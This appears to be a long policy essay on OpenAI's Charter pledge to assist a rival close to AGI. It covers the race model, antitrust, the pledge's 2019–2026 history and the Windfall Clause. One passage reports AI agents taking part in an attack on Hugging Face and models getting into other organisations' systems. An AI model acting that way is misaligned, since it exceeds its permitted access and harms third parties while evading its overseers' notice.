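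Earlier emails make the pledge look harder to keep. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would probably develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship.

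DeepMind was the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help in 2018. If OpenAI's founders still saw DeepMind as they had seven months earlier, they would not have considered it value-aligned, and OpenAI could have kept racing against the company it most expected to lose to. The value-alignment condition is defensible because it exists to rule out helping a would-be dictator, which nobody should do. But it also means the pledge might have had no effect on the race the founders had in mind when they wrote it.

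### The theory of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem that later worried OpenAI, in which n teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is a success with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and a disaster with probability 1 − s.

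A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining variable, μ, is the importance of skill. If μ is large, the best team usually wins however careful it is, so teams gain little by being less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance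 when

s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety.

They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
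| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here, with one exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

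Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, so a leader that sees a competitor just behind it takes more risks. With two completely hostile teams and μ set at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if they know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When enmity is milder, as the table shows, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

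Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and that joint projects and shared aims could reduce enmity. A team that stops competing and helps a rival does both to some extent, but the effect depends on who else is racing. When one of two teams withdraws, the race ends and the other has no reason to cut corners. But if there are five completely hostile teams that know nothing about one another, one team's withdrawal lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%. Withdrawal helps more if the team that leaves is the runner-up and everyone knows it, because the leader's average lead then doubles and the chance of disaster falls from 83% to 67%. OpenAI's pledge would therefore help most if OpenAI were second and few others were close behind.

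The percentages are only illustrations. In the model, the outcome depends entirely on the first AI, all teams dislike one another equally, and there are no customers or laws. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety precautions slow a team down, which Brundage questioned in the reading group on Bostrom's book.

### When helping is better than racing

A small calculation shows what OpenAI would have to believe in order to keep its promise. The figures are invented for illustration and come from no source. If OpenAI assists the rival, the chance of disaster is 10%. If it races, the chance of disaster is 30%, and OpenAI has a 30% chance of finishing first. Let OpenAI value its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe success by the rival at v. Its prospects are then worth

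assist: 0.9v

race: 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7v) = 0.21 + 0.49v

Assisting is better when 0.41v is greater than 0.21, or when v is above about 0.51. OpenAI would have to value a safe win by the rival slightly more than half as much as its own.

The threshold depends on the other figures. If OpenAI had an even chance of finishing first, v would have to be above 0.64, so the pledge is hardest to keep when the race is close. If racing raised the chance of disaster to 50% instead of 30%, v would only have to be above 0.27. If racing added no danger, OpenAI would do better by assisting only if it valued the rival's success more than its own.

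Since OpenAI cannot know how the rival will behave after it wins, v is an average over the possibilities. Suppose OpenAI would value a rival that shares AGI as promised at 0.8 and one that seizes power at 0. If OpenAI thinks the rival has a 60% chance of sharing, v is 0.48 and OpenAI should race. At 70%, v is 0.56 and it should assist. A slightly better opinion of the rival's values reverses the decision, even though racing is equally dangerous in both cases.

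### Who judges the rival, and on what evidence

OpenAI named no judge, so it would decide whether a rival qualified. It could concede that a competitor was ahead but still disqualify it as careless about safety. The people deciding would also have to give up years of their own work if they said yes. A rival's public statements of values would not settle the question, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had signed the Asilomar principles by August 2018, including the "Common Good" principle.

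An outside panel could instead decide whether a rival qualifies for help, if both companies let it see their confidential work. Or OpenAI could publish its criteria early and apply them to each main competitor every year, before any of them came close to building AGI. If OpenAI had judged a rival responsible three years in a row, it would find it awkward to reverse that judgment just when the pledge required it to help.

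It is also hard to tell how close a rival is. AI companies keep their most advanced work secret, and OpenAI itself expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons. Even people who know the research well make poor forecasts. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved and AI should consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by July 2020.

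A rival's computers are easier to observe than its ideas, because large data centres are hard to hide. But observers can use them to judge how close the rival is to AGI only if they know how much computing power AGI requires. In the same July 2017 email, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough. Two honest experts with different estimates could look at the same data centre and disagree about whether its owner had met the pledge's trigger condition.

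The strongest answer is that a leader who wants OpenAI's help has a reason to reveal its progress. The leader might exaggerate to remove a competitor, but OpenAI could ask for proof before it stopped competing. Such openness seems to conflict with the finding that information makes races more dangerous. In the model, though, teams can respond to what they learn only by changing their level of safety, whereas a pledge also lets the runner-up stop competing.

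### Two labs that wait for each other

Other labs might copy the pledge. If two labs had made it and each thought the other had a 55% chance of success within two years, both would stop, and each would offer its help to a project that no longer existed. More likely, each lab would think itself slightly ahead and expect the other to give way, so neither would stop.

The labs could settle this by agreeing to form a joint project or to let an outsider choose which of them continues. If both stopped work while they negotiated, little harm would follow because nobody would be rushing to finish, unless a third lab that had made no such pledge was close enough to overtake them. Pledging labs would do best to agree on a procedure years beforehand, but such talks between competitors can break the law.

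### What a helper can safely hand over

Some kinds of help would make the danger worse. If OpenAI lent the leader its best engineers, AGI might arrive sooner, which would help only if the leader spent the time saved on safety. If OpenAI handed over code and finished models, more people would have access to them, and they could be stolen from more places. Sutskever had made a similar point in a January 2016 email about publishing research openly. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI.

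If OpenAI were careful, it would begin with help that is useful mainly for safety. It could look for faults in the leading project's system, share research on how to control such systems, and lend its safety researchers. It could also lend computing power a month at a time, for safety work only, and withdraw it if the project used it for anything else. Safety help can still have commercial value, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. But this kind of help does little damage if OpenAI has misjudged the project, which matters a great deal because the decision to assist depends so heavily on trust.

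### Whether investors could stop it

When OpenAI published the Charter, it was a nonprofit with no shareholders to complain of lost profits. In 2019 it took on investors and capped their returns. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk that March, OpenAI said that investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only board members without a financial stake would vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Under those terms, investors could not have vetoed a decision to assist a rival.

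Investors could still have refused to put in more money, and staff whose shares had become worthless could have left for a competitor that was still racing. Losing funding would have mattered less than it seems, because a lab that has stopped trying to build AGI first needs far less money. Losing staff would have been more serious, because if OpenAI's best researchers had all moved to a careless third lab, OpenAI would have kept its promise without making the race any safer.

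### Whether competition law allows it

Competition law exists to prevent a company from ceasing to compete with a rival and helping it instead. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, assessed the pledge under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. Article 101 can apply to two American companies if their agreement affects trade in Europe, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

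A promise that OpenAI makes alone falls outside Article 101, because it is not an agreement. The risk arises when competitors publish matching promises. When the European Commission, which enforces Article 101, investigated container shipping lines, it took the preliminary view that they could break the law merely by announcing future price rises in public, since each then knew what the others would do. Companies can also break the law by reaching an understanding that they never carry out. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to make the same pledge. This rules out early talks that could settle which of two labs should stop competing and help the other.

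OpenAI could stop competing without breaking Article 101 if it acted alone, for example by slowing down or moving its researchers to safety work, and did not discuss the timing or method with the rival. Assisting the rival would be harder to do legally, because it nearly always requires an agreement, and the clause itself mentions agreements.

Some joint research agreements were exempt. Under the rules that Hua and Belfield applied, which ran until the end of 2022, companies improving an existing technology could qualify only if their combined market share was no more than 25%. The leading AI developer might well exceed that. Companies creating an entirely new kind of product did not have to meet this limit, but their cooperation was not allowed to eliminate effective competition in innovation.

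Outside the exemption, Hua and Belfield see the most risk when two companies that could each have built the technology alone begin to cooperate late, with no strong competitor left. They see the least risk when the companies begin early and neither could have succeeded without the other. OpenAI's pledge is closer to the first case, because a rival with better-than-even odds of success within two years is already far along, and OpenAI aims to be at the cutting edge itself.

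The two companies could still argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. They would have to prove that their cooperation improves the product, that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve this, that users get a fair share of the gain, and that some real competition remains. Regulators can accept such arguments, as when two engineering firms pool their research on a car part that saves fuel. But the benefit of a calmer race is harder to measure than fuel savings, and competition authorities generally expect rivalry to make products better and safer. They might also ask why outside audits of the leader would not work just as well.

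The last condition conflicts with the pledge. If every serious competitor joined the leader, the race would end, but no competition would remain. Hua and Belfield suggest that enough companies should cooperate to ease the race while a few strong ones stay outside, which they think is likely anyway because some will refuse to join. This might satisfy a regulator, but the leader would still have close competitors. Their other suggestions would compromise the pledge less. The helper should move its staff to safety research instead of dismissing them, and the partners should point to savings from combining complementary skills, since these are easier to prove than gains in safety.

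Hua and Belfield were predicting how officials would apply general rules to an arrangement that nobody had yet tried. A full merger would raise separate questions because it might need official approval. According to Lawfare, American AI labs also fear that working together on safety will bring scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has asked for clearer rules. Governments could remove much of this risk by announcing in advance which kinds of safety cooperation they will allow. Without that assurance, the legally safest way for a lab to keep a pledge like OpenAI's is to decide on its own to stop competing and to publish its safety research for everyone, including the leader.

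## What happened to the assist pledge, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI kept the assist pledge in its Charter while it took on investors, released ChatGPT, dismissed and rehired its chief executive, and changed its corporate structure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the Charter back to a copy archived on 11 March 2019 and reports that its text had not changed since. But OpenAI began to give a different description of its plans for working with rivals, and in April 2026 it published new principles that left the pledge out.

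### The 2023 paraphrase

In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI summarised the pledge in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as a clause about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them" in the last stage of AGI development. This summary was narrower than the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to assist "this project", meaning the rival's whole attempt to build AGI. OpenAI could have done what the summary described by sharing its research on controlling AI systems with the rival and keeping all its engineers and computers, but the rival could fairly have said that the Charter promised more.

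The paraphrase was also broader than the Charter in one respect, because OpenAI wrote of "other organizations" without saying that they had to share its values or take safety seriously. This is reasonable if the help is limited to safety, because a careless lab needs safety research more than a careful one. The paraphrase still included the promise to stop racing but left out the two-year trigger.

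This was one sentence in a long essay, and OpenAI did not present it as an amendment. OpenAI listed the clause, its cap on investors' returns, and its nonprofit's power to overrule investors as three reasons to trust that the company would not put profit ahead of safety. Still, the sentence shows how OpenAI's leaders understood the pledge, or wanted others to understand it, five years after they made it.

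The Charter and the 2023 essay also define AGI differently. The Charter defines it as AI that can do most paid work, and the essay as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Much paid work is physical, so a rival whose system was brilliant at science but could not control a robot might be close to AGI by the essay's definition but not by the Charter's. OpenAI would have to choose a definition before it could say whether the pledge's trigger had been met.

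The essay contains another answer to the danger of a late race. OpenAI expected that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate and slow down at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced of them might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. Such an agreement would slow every developer without requiring any of them to drop out. A runner-up would find this much easier to accept than the pledge, but it would need other developers to agree.

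### The merger talks with Anthropic

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Over the next few days, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen link the board conflict to OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a business for the sake of safety.

Accounts of these talks differ on who approached whom. Reuters reported that week, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies, and that he had declined both. Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board during the talks, said in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he remembered Anthropic proposing to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Helen Toner, another director,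 had contacted Anthropic first or Anthropic had contacted her.

Both accounts may be partly right, since a director could have called about the vacant job and Anthropic could have responded with a larger proposal. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the talks ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He had opposed the plan and was testifying long after the event, so his memory of the others' enthusiasm may not be fully reliable.

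Sutskever did not describe anyone invoking the pledge, and its conditions would have been hard to meet. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, was then widely considered the strongest available, so the leading lab would have been joining one behind it. The merger would have ended the competition between the two labs, as the pledge was meant to do, but the directors had just removed their chief executive and needed another, which gave them an urgent reason to talk regardless of how close Anthropic was to AGI.

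The crisis showed how much the pledge would depend on OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman came back, and he was back within five days. The board could legally order the company to assist a rival, but if most employees refused, it would have little left to offer that rival. In 2023 the employees had another company ready to hire them, as the staff of any leading AI lab probably would today.

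### A rule for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. OpenAI added that it might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

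The rule does not contradict the pledge, because OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that was about to succeed, whereas the rule would allow it to loosen its safeguards in response to a careless one. There are good reasons for the rule. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, withholding it may not protect anyone, and the rule's conditions are stricter than just matching competitors.

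But the rule gives OpenAI another incentive to think badly of its rivals. Under the pledge, OpenAI could already keep racing if it judged a leading competitor careless. Now the same judgment might also allow it to relax its own safeguards.

OpenAI also has a rule for stopping when its own model becomes too dangerous. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused some training and testing of a model called Astra when it approached the framework's "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure, criticised the company for not having already written safeguards for that level. Even so, the pause shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a leading model for a time. OpenAI could test that model itself and resume the work later, whereas under the pledge it would have to judge a rival's system it could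 not see and might never resume its own work.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. The pledge could easily have disappeared in the restructuring, because OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter.

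Delaware's condition is worded more strongly than California's. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company would have the same mission as the nonprofit, including "using the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'" to carry it out. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use". OpenAI could meet the duty to publish alone by keeping the Charter on its website. The clause about the principles goes further, because the attorney general relied on it as a true statement of what the company would do.

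Neither attorney general mentioned the assist pledge separately, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats it as renewed because it is one of the Charter's commitments. The statement quotes an attorney in the Delaware office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The quote is good evidence that Delaware took the Charter seriously, but it does not show that anyone discussed what would happen if a competitor came close to AGI.

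It is much less clear whether OpenAI may change the Charter. California must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, including a new mission for the company, a change in who controls it, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Changes to the OpenAI Charter are not on that list. The list does mention the company's "Delaware charter", but that is its certificate of incorporation, a separate legal document. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval for some changes, but the Charter is not listed there either. Delaware asked for advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, and its lawyers could argue that this covers removing the pledge.

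California's agreement also describes the Charter "as published" on OpenAI's website. This could mean the text posted in October 2025 or whatever text OpenAI puts there. If OpenAI deleted the pledge and the state objected, the two sides could take the question to court in San Francisco, the venue the agreement names for disputes. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

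Not For Private Gain accepts that the pledge does not legally bind OpenAI, because the company did not write it into its certificate of incorporation. The pledge may still constrain OpenAI's directors indirectly. On safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and the pledge appears in the Charter under "Long-term safety". If a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue, the directors would have to ask which choice was better for humanity, and could not refuse to stop because investors would lose money.

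A court might not accept this, because giving up a race also looks like a major business decision, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". Shareholders could respond too, since they can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Even the nonprofit would lose financially, since it owns about a quarter of the company and will receive more shares if the share price rises tenfold.

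The natural body to raise the question is the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is the only nonprofit director barred from sitting on the company's board. He testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that nobody had resisted. The committee can halt the release of OpenAI's own models, but it has no stated power to send staff or computers to a competitor. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no public evidence by September 2026 that the committee's part-time members had any staff of their own to help oversee the company. A part-time committee without its own staff would struggle to assess a rival lab.

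### Altman's new principles

On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist pledge is not among them. In the closest passage, under resilience, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious problems have been solved well enough before OpenAI goes further.

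The three versions compare as follows:

| | Charter (2018) | *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI works with | One value-aligned, safety-conscious project | Other organisations | Governments, international agencies and other AGI developers |
| When | The project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does | The late stage of AGI development | When serious alignment, safety or social problems need solving |
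| What OpenAI does | Stops competing and starts assisting | Helps to advance safety instead of racing | Collaborates before continuing its own work |
| How firmly | "We commit" | A summary of the Charter's clause | "We expect" |

The biggest difference is that in 2018 OpenAI was prepared to let somebody else finish, while in 2026 it expected to pause with others and then carry on. The newer plan has the advantage that nobody has to pick the winner or decide whether its values are good enough, since a problem that endangers everyone is a reason to pause no matter who is ahead. But the plan contains no condition that an outsider could check. Altman did not say how serious a problem must be to justify a pause, or what OpenAI would do if the others refused.

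Altman's post did not withdraw or even mention the Charter, and OpenAI still had the full Charter, including the pledge, on its website two months later, on 24 June 2026. Some readers wrongly concluded that OpenAI had abolished the pledge. One commentary, *Their principles*, declared it "gone" and contrasted the firm verbs of 2018 with the softer ones of 2026. That contrast is fair for the passage on collaboration, although Altman writes "we will" in several other places.

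OpenAI therefore had two sets of principles at once. It introduced the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, but in a policy agenda of 3 June, it described its work as guided by the five new ones (OpenAI, 2026). No one has shown that OpenAI has since repealed the Charter, so the pledge appears to stand, although OpenAI has stopped talking about it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a November 2026 study of how AI companies are structured, still quoted the Charter as OpenAI's position. However, it used a copy last consulted in October 2025, which is weak evidence of what the website said a year later.

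Altman promised in the same post to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. If he meant to drop the pledge, he should have explained why, and he could have made a serious argument that it risked concentrating power. He began the post by contrasting a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is spread among people, and he strongly preferred the second. If every lab that fell behind joined the leader, a single project would end up with nearly all the talent and computing power. People who fear concentrated power more than a reckless race have good reason to dislike the pledge.

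Altman's answer to concentration has a weakness, though. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he wrote about giving everyone access to AI but did not discuss having many competing providers. If a billion people use one company's system, that company still decides what the system will do for them. OpenAI's later *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), which proposed shared safety standards, did argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

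The day after Altman published his principles, OpenAI also dropped an arrangement that might have helped it apply the old ones. Its contract with Microsoft had given Microsoft fewer rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when it had. According to press reports cited by Willison, they had once defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. On 27 April 2026 they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The panel was the closest OpenAI had come to letting outsiders decide what counts as AGI. It was meant to judge only OpenAI's system, and only once it was finished, but the same experts could have considered how close a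 rival was.

### Whether Anthropic qualified in 2026

In the spring of 2026, a blogger argued that the pledge already bound OpenAI to stop competing. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the blogger noted that Altman had shortened his AGI forecast to roughly two years, the period in the Charter's trigger. The blogger also argued that a rival was ahead, because OpenAI's best models ranked below those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards.

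Anthropic is the easier of the two rivals to test, because its founders left OpenAI and its stated purpose is close to OpenAI's. Its certificate of incorporation, which Lévesque quotes, commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If a written mission is enough to make a company value-aligned, Anthropic qualifies, but so does Google DeepMind, which also says it builds AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The condition would then exclude almost nobody.

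If the condition means that OpenAI must trust the people in charge, Anthropic did poorly on it in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amodei had called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", while Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". At a summit, the two men refused to hold hands for a group photograph with the Indian prime minister. Fortune also noted that both companies had signed voluntary safety commitments. The Charter's condition is about the future, and two people who dislike each other can still want the same one. Altman would find it hard to judge Anthropic fairly, but also hard to argue that a quarrel over an advertisement made it unfit to build AGI.

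Anthropic has a better claim to be safety-conscious, though it has had accidents. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems after the companies accidentally left them in an environment without proper barriers. Critics also accuse Anthropic's leaders of weakening earlier safety commitments. But OpenAI could hardly disqualify Anthropic on these grounds. In July 2026, around 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain describes this as arguably the most serious of the incidents.

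The pledge's term "safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and on that reading Anthropic qualified in 2026. OpenAI might answer that no lab is careful enough. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But if "safety-conscious" required a solution, no lab would qualify and the pledge could never take effect. Pachocki's remark strengthens the case for the pledge, because he describes something very close to the late-stage race that OpenAI feared in 2018.

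### Whether any rival was close enough

The blogger's argument is weakest on the odds. "AGI in about two years" is a forecast about whoever gets there first, but the Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance that one particular project succeeds within two years. If Altman's forecast means a 50% chance that somebody builds AGI in that time, Anthropic's own chance is at most 50%. It is lower if there is any chance that another lab succeeds within the two years and Anthropic doesn't.

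The gap can be quite large. Suppose that each month until a lab finishes, the chance that one does is the same, and that the chance of one finishing within 24 months is 50%. Suppose also that Anthropic always finishes six months after the first lab. Anthropic then finishes within 24 months only if the first lab finishes within 18, which has about a 41% chance. For Anthropic to have even odds, the first lab would need even odds of finishing within 18 months, equivalent to about a 60% chance within two years. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that the forecast probability for the whole industry has to be considerably higher than 50% before a lab that might come second meets the condition.

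Altman presumably also thought that OpenAI had a good chance of building AGI first. The pledge applies only if a rival comes close "before we do", so if he expected OpenAI to build AGI in two years and Anthropic to follow, his forecast would not oblige OpenAI to assist Anthropic.

The leaderboards cited to rule this out are a poor guide to which company is closest to AGI. They usually compare models that the public can already use, while labs keep their newest ones private for months. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. Leaderboards also tend to measure how well a model answers questions or completes short tasks, whereas AGI in the Charter's sense must do most paid work with little supervision. A company a few points behind in April could have had a stronger model in testing, and the order changes often as labs release new models.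 The rankings would have been much better evidence if Anthropic had stayed well ahead for a year, on long projects as well as short ones.

If the rankings were right, OpenAI was behind two rivals, Anthropic and Google, and its dropping out might not have made the race safer. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's care depends on its lead over the runner-up, which doesn't change if the third team drops out. With three completely hostile teams and the other assumptions as before, the average chance of disaster is 75% both before and after the third team leaves. The chance falls from 67% to 50% if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, but labs that read leaderboards know at least something about one another.

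So if OpenAI really was third, its withdrawal could have left the other two labs racing almost as hard as before. To make the leader safer, OpenAI would have had to help it widen its lead over the runner-up by lending it engineers or computing power. The Charter's phrase "start assisting this project" permits that, but it goes well beyond the help with safety that OpenAI described in 2023. But a third-placed lab may be about to overtake the others, in which case its withdrawal would do more good than the model suggests.

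On the evidence available in 2026, the blogger had not shown that the trigger was met. Anthropic qualified on safety, and arguably on values, but nobody had shown that it had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, or that it was closer than OpenAI. The blogger's argument still has some force, because OpenAI called those odds only a "typical" trigger. If a rival had a 45% chance and the race were already making everyone careless, a company that cared about the purpose of its promise would act on it without waiting for the odds to pass 50%.

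In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first public report on its mission to confirm that it still stood by the pledge and to describe what it had done to prepare to carry it out. OpenAI's agreement with California requires such a report at least once a year, and the first was due in the autumn of 2026.

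## How the Windfall Clause was designed

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. It took its name and basic idea from Bostrom's sketch and worked out in much more detail how much a firm would owe and who might receive the money. To keep its pledge, OpenAI would have to judge how close a rival is to AGI and whether to trust it, whereas a firm that signed the Windfall Clause would need only its own accounts and a figure for the size of the world economy.

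Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, began the work in 2018 as an intern at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), he said that researchers there had liked the idea for a while but had not pursued it because of legal doubts. When the report came out, he was working for OpenAI, which had helped fund the report. He thought the Clause would make the common good principle testable, since outsiders could compare a firm's actions with what it had signed.

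### Who signs, and when

O'Keefe and colleagues would let a country, a university or a group of researchers sign the Windfall Clause, but they focus on private companies, which lead AI development. The other party to the contract is the distributor, a body that receives the money and either spends it or passes it on. The contract gives the distributor a legal right to demand payment, which nobody has when a company only announces that it will give money away.

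The schedule covers all of a signatory's profits before income taxes, whether or not they come from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues left open how to treat profits that a firm sensibly reinvests. As a rough guide, they call a firm's annual profits a windfall if the total is at least 1% of gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual output.

Firms have to sign early because the promise becomes more expensive as their prospects improve. If a firm has a 1% chance of one day owing $500 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $5 billion, or less after discounting for the long wait. If that chance rises to 50%, the expected cost rises to $250 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected people to make better decisions if they negotiated in calm times, before some had become vastly richer and others resentful.

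### What the payment schedule has to do

O’Keefe and colleagues call the schedule that sets the payments the windfall function, and they want it to meet six requirements:

| Requirement | What it means | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can easily tell whether a firm has paid what it owes | Avoids costly disputes and makes the contract easier to enforce |
| Scale-sensitivity | The payment depends on the size of the world economy at the time | A profit that looks enormous today may look modest in a much richer world |
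| Adequacy | The payment is large enough to ease the problems that AI causes | A token sum would do little about mass unemployment or extreme inequality |
| Pre-windfall commitment | Firms pay small sums before their profits reach the windfall level | Tests the system and shows that the firm intends to be bound |
| Incentive alignment | A firm always keeps more money if it earns more | Removes a reason to hold profits down or hide them |
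| Competitiveness | Signatories can still compete with firms that have not signed | Otherwise less generous firms might win |

Adequacy and competitiveness conflict because a firm cannot invest the money it gives to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the pre-windfall payments also make it harder to persuade firms to adopt the Clause, since a firm would start paying sooner. They wanted these payments anyway, partly so that the distributors would set up their procedures while the sums were still small and nobody had much reason to fight over them.

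### The brackets

Their illustrative schedule works like a progressive income tax. It divides a firm's yearly profits into brackets by their size relative to GWP, and each rate applies only to the profits inside its own bracket:

| Part of the year's profits | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% |

The 1% rate is roughly the share of pre-tax profits that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. To reach the top bracket, a firm that kept 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit would need sales equal to half of GWP.

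Write p for the firm's profits and W for its payment, both as percentages of GWP. Then

W = 0, if p is at most 0.1

W = 0.01 × (p − 0.1), if p is between 0.1 and 1

W = 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1), if p is between 1 and 10

W = 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10), if p is above 10

In the first of the report's two worked examples, a firm has profits of 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits. The same formula gives these results at other levels:

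| Profits (% of GWP) | Payment (% of GWP) | Share of profits paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.209 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.809 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.809 | 18% |
| 20 | 6.809 | 34% |

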